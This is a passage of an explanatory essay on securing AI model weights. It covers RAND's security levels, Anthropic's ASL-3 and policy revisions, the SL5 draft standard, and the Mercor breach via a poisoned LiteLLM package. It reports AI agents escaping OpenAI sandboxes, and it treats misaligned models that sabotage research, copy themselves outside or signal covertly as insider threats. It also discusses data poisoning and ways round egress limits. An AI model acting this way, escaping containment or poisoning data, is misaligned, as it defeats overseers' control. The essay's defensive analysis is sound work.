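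In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate these costs.

### The objection from open-weight models

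Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. SL4 may not be worth its cost if an open-weight model will soon match the protected one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On that estimate, guarding the weights delays public access to similar capabilities by about four months. The difference on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

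The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI had earlier put it at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applies to Epoch's index, a gap of four months becomes nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, gives a range of roughly three to seven months on the same index. It also warns that such comparisons test models in simple, standard set-ups rather than in the coding tools that their developers trained them to use.

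General capability is also a poor guide to how dangerous a theft would be. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking ability, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. That time could be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. The lag also depends partly on the security that the objection questions, because a thief who copied each new model would have no lag.

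Thiergart's main reply is that closer competition makes sabotage more likely. If two countries were level and AI had begun to automate AI research, damage to one side's models could put it permanently behind. This is a good reason to secure a data centre but only partly supports RAND's levels, which concern theft. Many of the same controls would help against sabotage, but a saboteur doesn't need to get terabytes of data out of the building. She adds that other states with strong hackers would still have reasons to attack, even if China had caught up.

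The objection is strongest for an ordinary model that open ones will soon match. RAND allows for this, since it doesn't prescribe a level for every model and sees no value in guarding copies of one that is already public. The case for SL4 or SL5 depends on how much harm someone could do with a stolen copy of a particular model before open models match it, which is why some developers now tie their security to capability thresholds.

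### Where developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She based this on her own dealings with the companies, which do not publish their levels, and she did not say which companies were at which level.

Even then it may have been generous. In the same talk, Thiergart said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which the SL2 controls forbid. She also said that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which many people regard as a leader in security. SL3 is meant to stop insiders like him.

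OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident is newer but less direct evidence. The credential that OpenAI's sandboxes shared did not meet even SL1, which includes least privilege. But that lapse was in a test environment, and a company may guard its weights much better than its test machines.

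## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and security tied to model capability

RAND's scale leaves developers to decide which level a particular model needs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, decides based on what a model can do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. These safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was Anthropic's first model under the third tier, ASL-3.

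ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard makes it harder to misuse the model through Anthropic's products. It relies mainly on classifiers, which are separate language models that read each request and answer and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only content about biological weapons. The security standard protects the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

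### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, so Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model whether or not that model turned out to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice with them.

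Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was also more worrying, and it used tools more effectively. Some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a sister model, improved less and didn't come near the threshold.

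Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out from these results that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It also concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. The account of the results gives no scores, so readers can't judge from it how close the model came to the threshold.

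### The attackers it leaves out

The security standard aims to protect the weights against most attackers, including activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use the same general methods against many targets. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic excludes these attackers because it expects the model to add little to the harm they can already do.

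Anthropic counts an employee as a "sophisticated" insider if that person has access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time. All other employees are "basic" insiders. The distinction depends only on access, not on skill or training. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, so it excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic widened this exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past all the safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could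 steal the weights.

The first half of that argument is plausible, since a jailbreak can spread without anyone breaking into a data centre. The second half is weaker, because the number of people who could steal the weights matters less than the number who could use them afterwards. If a single engineer posted the weights online, everybody would have access to a model without safeguards.

The exclusion also means that ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite the shared number. SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access. If a system is only as secure as its least protected route of attack, meeting ASL-3 does not guarantee meeting SL3, however good the system's other defences are.

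### Approval by two people and the other controls

Anthropic's threat model covers six routes to the model weights: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins and coercion, cloud services, the expansion of limited access into wider access, and the removal of data. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls against attacks by these routes.

Of these controls, two-person approval protects the weights most directly. An employee who needs access has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one account therefore can't get access without the second person's approval. The control also gives some protection against the insiders whom the standard excludes, since a dishonest engineer would have to persuade or deceive a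 colleague. But the colleague reviews only the request, not what happens afterwards, and will probably approve it if the reason sounds routine.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff computers, which blocks simple malware. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature showing who made them. Claude helps review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files. This saves time, but it also makes a model part of the process that protects models, so the threat model should cover instructions hidden in the code under review.

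The programme also includes ordinary corporate security measures, such as separate network zones, central logs and decoy systems that reveal intruders. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work in or around security, and it reported 5.2%. It listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Large organisations usually have some exceptions, but each one leaves some people or machines unprotected by that control. Outside auditors suggested important improvements to the initial design, though the company's account does not list them.

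### What an egress limit can and cannot do

Anthropic describes one control as more experimental than the rest. Like the limits that RAND suggests, it restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. The minimum time for a copy to leave is

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. Transferring one terabyte (10¹² bytes) at one megabit per second (10⁶ bits per second) takes 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe Anthropic's models or its actual limits.

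| Rate limit | 1 TB file | 100 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Slowing a theft only helps if someone notices it before it finishes. In July 2026, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came 11 days after its agents' second escape. At one megabit per second, a thief who went unnoticed for that long could remove about 119 GB. That is 12% of the full file, which may be useless on its own, but it is enough time to take the entire compressed copy.

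The limit also has to leave room for legitimate work. An answer of about 1,000 words is roughly 6 KB, so one megabit per second is enough for about 20 such answers a second, far too few for a popular service. The company can give each group of machines its own allowance, but an attacker who controls ten groups can then take a different part of the file from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

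An egress limit doesn't stop attacks that avoid sending a large file over the network. Someone could steal a disk, run the model on the company's own machines and send out only the answers, or alter or delete the weights.

Even so, setting a limit has a side benefit that may be as valuable as the delay. Anthropic found that to set one, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

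### Weak points of "if capability, then safeguard"

Under ASL-3, if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have a certain safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company activated ASL-3, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the first version, Anthropic had already promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, later versions up to 2.2 kept the elements of the first.

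The rule spares a company the expense of guarding harmless models, and it makes the company decide how to handle a dangerous one before it has a finished product and impatient customers. However, the rule depends on measurements of capability, which are poor. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, which is when the answer matters. It is sensible to act as soon as the company can't rule out the capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but this works only if the company is willing to pay for safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

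The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard the measurement can get. Under version 3.4, a model can meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Double the rate means two normal years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together have the effect of multiplying computing power by 9 in a normal year, double the rate means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a single year, not 18.

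*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, traces what happened next through Anthropic's published documents. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

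The two statements are compatible because the threshold allows for expectations as well as observations. This is also prudent, since a measured trend describes past research. But as Zinner points out, outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic removed some of them from the public version of its risk report on the grounds that they could help competitors.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer can discover a new capability in an afternoon of testing but can't build a secure data centre that quickly. If it starts on safeguards only after a model crosses a threshold, it must either stop work or go ahead without them. Anthropic began work on ASL-3 early for this reason, but its egress limits were still preliminary when it released the model they were meant to protect.

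Lastly, Anthropic writes the rule, measures the model and decides whether the safeguard is good enough. It can also change any of the three, as with the exclusion of insiders. In 2026, it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May and its threshold for automated research in April and July. These revisions may well be improvements, and Anthropic publishes a changelog and needs its board's approval to make them. But a threshold only weakly binds a company that can redefine it as its models get close, even if every new definition is reasonable.

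### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. The basic change was to separate what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Four revisions, up to version 3.4 of 8 July, refined the thresholds and the arrangements for outside review but kept this separation. The table shows how version 3.4 applies it to security.

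| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
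| AI systems that could secretly sabotage important work | Publish the state of its monitoring and the level of risk | Compartments, restrictions and code review that limit what the AI can sabotage |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

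The second and fourth rows contain the largest gaps. Anthropic thinks that models with these abilities probably need protection against most standard operations by leading state hackers, but on its own it promises only research towards that protection. The recommendation in the fourth row also covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, whereas ASL-3 excludes anyone who can get access to the weights.

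Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build better defences while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the others. Its second reason is that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. Under the new policy, developers should make a strong argument that the risk is low, but they can choose which controls to use.

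The first argument applies more to holding back a product than to protecting weights. A company that holds back a product may just lose customers to a less careful rival. But protecting weights mainly keeps thieves from getting the company's own model, which is valuable whatever its rivals do, at least until someone can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The industry-wide recommendation adds that developers that all follow a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, which could make the required defences cheaper.

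The flexibility also makes compliance harder to audit. An auditor can check whether two people approved each request for access much more easily than whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some cases, but these depend on competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the automated-research threshold) and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless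 about safety. The determination of November 2026 rested on models that did not yet exist, so it is unclear whether it brings either commitment closer to taking effect.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin describes the change accurately. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

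Version 3 replaces the old promises with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". It grades its own progress, and in October 2026 it reported that it had met one goal early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes that goal as an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The risk reports give outsiders more usable information, as METR's calculation showed. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to assess the risk, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements.

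### The delay of November 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly for security reasons, though the policy did not require it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development and listed steps the company had taken voluntarily. One step, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to move the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

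Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were, and AI tools that search for flaws are finding large numbers of them across the industry. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write, so its threat model includes fewer suppliers but has to give more weight to Claude.

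The delay is the clearest case in this policy's history of security determining a model's schedule. It is also good evidence that security work takes longer than a training schedule allows, because the company had been building ASL-3 protections since early 2025 and still needed at least six more weeks.

But outsiders cannot verify the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is ready. It concedes that the schedule probably did change. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing. The best outside assurance about the delay is the legal risk of making a false statement in that filing, under securities law written to protect investors.

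### Voluntary frameworks and legal duties

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar policies, and the European Union's AI Act makes security a legal duty. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties recommended security to "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds, and uses RAND's scale directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. All of these documents can change quickly, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

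| Document | What triggers the security | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 (September 2025) | A critical capability level | About SL2 for weapons, hacking and manipulation; SL3 if a model greatly speeds up AI research; SL4 if it can automate that research | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | At High, security controls against theft of the weights; at Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Voluntary |
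| OpenAI's added rules for Astra (August 2026) | Possible Critical ability in hacking | Virtual machines; no direct or indirect internet access except through a cached service; monitoring of all use with tools | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale | A stated security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers without state backing; controls to match | Voluntary to sign |
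| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Legal duty |

For a broadly similar weapons threshold, Google DeepMind recommended about SL2, while Anthropic built ASL-3, which is meant to stop a stronger class of outside attacker. The two companies presumably disagree about how much a stolen model would add to the danger, or about what the extra security is worth. Both suggest about SL4 for fully automated AI research, though Anthropic does so only as a recommendation to the industry.

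OpenAI's rules for Astra are unusual because they apply inside the company, before release. They guard against the model itself trying to escape, whereas most of ASL-3 guards against people who want the model. The offline training environment that OpenAI adopted in September goes further. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models.

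The Code of Practice is stricter than ASL-3 about insiders, because signatories must include them in their security goal. It is less specific about how strong the defences must be and lets developers use alternative controls that achieve the same aims. A developer can decline to sign, but Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. A developer that breaches the article can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulator has wide discretion over what counts as "adequate", but this is still an outside judgement, whereas developers assess their own work under the voluntary frameworks.

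GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York, so a voluntary threshold can later become part of a legal one. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents, which lets it revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal obligations. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. Amodei's proposed legislation would cover those models. According to Mathur, it would require developers to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

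## A draft standard against the strongest state attackers

The SL5 Task Force, formed in March 2025, wants companies to be able to reach SL5, one level above the SL4 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest for models that could fully automate AI research. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to work out what SL5 would require.

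The draft addresses attackers at the top level of the scale in RAND (2024). These are state operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their knowledge is years ahead of anything public, and they can use access that their governments have built up over decades.

Besides the weights, the draft covers a company's research and software, the data going into its models (which an attacker could poison) and the answers the models produce (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). It aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Each company decides which of its models need this protection, and the draft calls them "covered models".

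Thiergart and colleagues expect that when a company is close to automating its research, its best models will be worth more doing that research than serving customers. The design depends on this expectation, because a network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet.

They also count misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as a kind of insider threat. But version 0.1 contains no controls specific to such models, and OpenAI's test environment failed four months later.

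### From the outer wall to the chip

The outermost layer is the building. People can use the protected network only inside a Red Zone, a space built to the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such facilities as having thick concrete walls, armed guards and whole areas where staff can't bring in even a fitness tracker. In the draft, the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

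Computers give off faint radio signals, from which a well-equipped listener can sometimes reconstruct data. Red Zones therefore need shielding, and the racks that hold covered models need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

The next layer is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. OpenAI's package service would have broken this rule because it had its own route to the internet. The network can still cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

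The Weight Enclaves, inside the network, hold the covered models and every system that reads their weights directly. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, and only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there, so nobody can write and run code interactively. If testing and signing took a day, a researcher studying a model's internals would need two working weeks to try ten small changes.

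Automated research would be unworkable under that rule, so the code for experiments that the models design doesn't need full human review. These experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges. This is the part of the design that most resembles OpenAI's sandboxes, and OpenAI's red-team agents escaped from virtual machines in September 2026. Agents that escaped here would still be inside the air gap, but they could reach other experiments and perhaps sabotage them.

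The innermost layer is the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. The host, the ordinary computer it is attached to, normally controls it. The host runs an operating system and a lot of other software, so it is much easier to break into. The draft requires the accelerator to protect its data even from the host. The accelerator receives encrypted data, blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the data and runs the signed code. It then encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. Before anyone sends it data, the accelerator can also prove cryptographically which chip it is and which firmware (built-in software) it is running.

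Signatures alone don't make this safe. A compromised host could run several small, validly signed operations in an order that moves secret data somewhere it can read. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, which a research design called Ascend-CC has demonstrated. Or the company could merge many operations into larger programs and check that no combination of them leaks anything. The second option doesn't need the chip maker's help, but makes the company's software more complicated.

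### Five tiers of staff

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to covered models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds obligations to those of the level before it.

| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | New obligations | Entry to Red Zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form; at SenL-1, a new check every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | With an escort |
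| SenL-3 | The same form; more frequent checks | Heavier | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | With an escort |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees as well | Heavier still | Two-person approval; notice of travel | With an escort |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews; a new check every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job | Without an escort, but two authorised people must be present |

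The gap between 18 and 13 months is surprisingly small, given that SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 covers custody of the weights. Most of the extra protection at the top comes from the interviews, the monitoring and the second person.

The last column causes a practical problem. The network is accessible only inside Red Zones, so a researcher who never touches the weights still needs either SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 escort the whole time she is at work. A company with 500 researchers would have to either clear hundreds of them as custodians, which weakens the point of having a top tier, or employ many escorts.

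### A batch of outside training data

The air gap makes it hard to get data out, but a company that trains models has to keep bringing data in. Thiergart and colleagues treat a purchased collection of scientific articles, for example, like a hardware component from an outside supplier, because either could arrive with an attack already inside it.

1. The articles go into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
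2. Automated detectors look for poisoned examples, jailbreaks and other content designed to make a model misbehave. They examine everything a model might read, including images and configuration files, and apply stricter thresholds to training data than to less risky material.
3. Anything suspicious or ambiguous goes into quarantine, where people decide whether to clear or reject it.
4. Articles that pass go into the SL5 Network. The company records which version of the detector checked them, so that it can check them again when a better one exists.

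The draft's overview suggests that all data goes through both automated detection and human review. But its detailed controls require people to review only what the detectors flag, and they let a company review only a sample of that. The workload explains these limits. If the collection held a billion documents and the detectors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a million harmless documents would go into quarantine. At a minute each, reviewing them would take eight people a year.

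A poisoned article that the detectors miss therefore enters without anyone reading it, and an attacker may need only a few hundred such documents. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is an open research problem and that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The draft still requires companies to use staging and to invest in better detectors. The assumed attacker could probably still use poisoned documents to get into the most protected part of the system. The other layers would make it hard for a poisoned model to send the weights out, but they would do much less to stop it from quietly spoiling the company's research.

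### Limits on data leaving, and training across several sites

The cap on data leaving an enclave is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft sets no figure, because the right cap depends on the size of the model and the attacker a company is defending against. The draft also assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately must leave. Companies can shrink those outputs, for instance by removing a model's working notes from its answers, or by sending out only the plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

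The same cap makes it very difficult to train one model at several sites. During training, each site works out how every weight should change, and the sites then combine their results. A full set of changes has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. If a thief would need three months to copy the model under the cap, one exchange between sites would also take about three months, unless the company can compress the changes far more than a thief could compress the weights.

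Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative workaround in which sites using reinforcement learning exchange disks once a day. A training run that updates its model every 30 seconds makes 2,880 updates a day, so the sites' copies of the model would diverge widely between deliveries. The disks would also give attackers a new target, since each would hold far more than the 1% of the weights that RAND's version of SL5 allows.

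Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether two or more encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance connection safe enough. If not, they accept that training across sites may be infeasible. A company would then have to fit its largest training runs into one building complex, so it needs to know this before it buys land.

### Why the draft starts with buildings and chips

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. Much of SL5 takes years. A chip's security features must be designed in before manufacture, so a company that asks for them once the chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation. Shielded walls are also hard to add to a data centre already full of machines.

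The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if the slow parts are already finished, so version 0.1 mainly covers those. It is written as an overlay on the NIST catalogue that the agency is also adapting for AI. It leaves most of the ordinary controls from existing high-security standards to later versions, so a company that met all its requirements would still fall short of SL5.

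This is security by design on an unusually long timescale, and it is risky because a company has to pay for the buildings before it knows whether it will need them. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Whether a company could build it

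The hardware needed to meet the draft standard did not exist in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so their security still depended on a part of the machine that the draft treats as untrusted. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

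A narrower version may be within reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, and claims that existing technology is enough to build one. The facility would run fixed software and use devices that let data through in only one direction. In May 2025, Thiergart wondered whether anyone could keep running models under SL5, and RAND's design suggests that some users could. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, where fixed software and limited connections may be acceptable, but these limits would not suit a research lab that changes its code every day. RAND bases its claim on a design and recommends building a prototype next.

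The limits of private vetting may be harder to overcome than those of chips. A company can give applicants a form modelled on the government's, but it can check the answers only against sources it can legally access. Local law may also limit how closely it monitors staff, and Thiergart and colleagues name California and Illinois as places where this is uncertain. They describe the five tiers as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but doubt that this will be enough.

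Using the government's own process has drawbacks too. Thiergart considers American clearances too slow for the industry, which employs a high proportion of foreign engineers, some of them irreplaceable. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of a later web copy that does not appear to be on an official site, now offers both routes. It rates a government partnership as the stronger route, though such a partnership may need new legal powers. The government may help with vetting, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 included this among the ways for agencies to work with AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

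The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The draft doesn't estimate the cost of meeting the standard, and nobody else has published a good estimate. The task force plans to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The cost probably won't be small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that stopping machines to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. Thiergart has said that AI engineers won't agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft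 addresses this by allowing city offices, but they must meet the same building rules.

### Contributors, revisions and adopters

The draft's acknowledgements list senior people including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the draft. The names are good evidence that people who run security at leading companies informed the draft, but they don't commit any company to following it. The authors also have a stake in the idea, since Thiergart now heads an organisation that is building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies.

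No version 0.2 appears to have been released. The SL5 Task Force's (2026) web copy is marked as updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1. In November, MATS still listed the next version as work to be done. The task force presented the standard and companion building rules at a workshop in July, where NIST (2026) also scheduled talks on RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. NIST has since published its own draft on data centre security, which is voluntary for private companies, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

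No AI company appears to have announced that it will adopt the SL5 draft, and the leading ones may be two levels below it. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, also said that neither was fully at SL3. She thinks they will need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government to get much further. Less than a month before the Financial Times report, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which is close to the situation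 that the SL5 draft was written for.

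## The Mercor breach and who can read training data

Under the SL5 draft, companies inspect purchased training data before it enters their networks, but this doesn't protect copies the supplier keeps. In March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, a San Francisco supplier that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a single break-in could expose the work of several competitors.

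### How the intruders got in

The attack began with a tool that Mercor's software supplier used. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. The group used it to steal credentials from a maintainer of LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. It then published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. These versions collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, from the machines that installed them.

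PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, date the first version to the morning of 24 March. The Next Web gives 27 March, but Mercor's own dates fit the 24th better. But blocking a package doesn't cancel the passwords it has already stolen. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

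Mercor says in the letter that it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but the intrusion lasted six days. Mercor also calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, but that description fits Trivy.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

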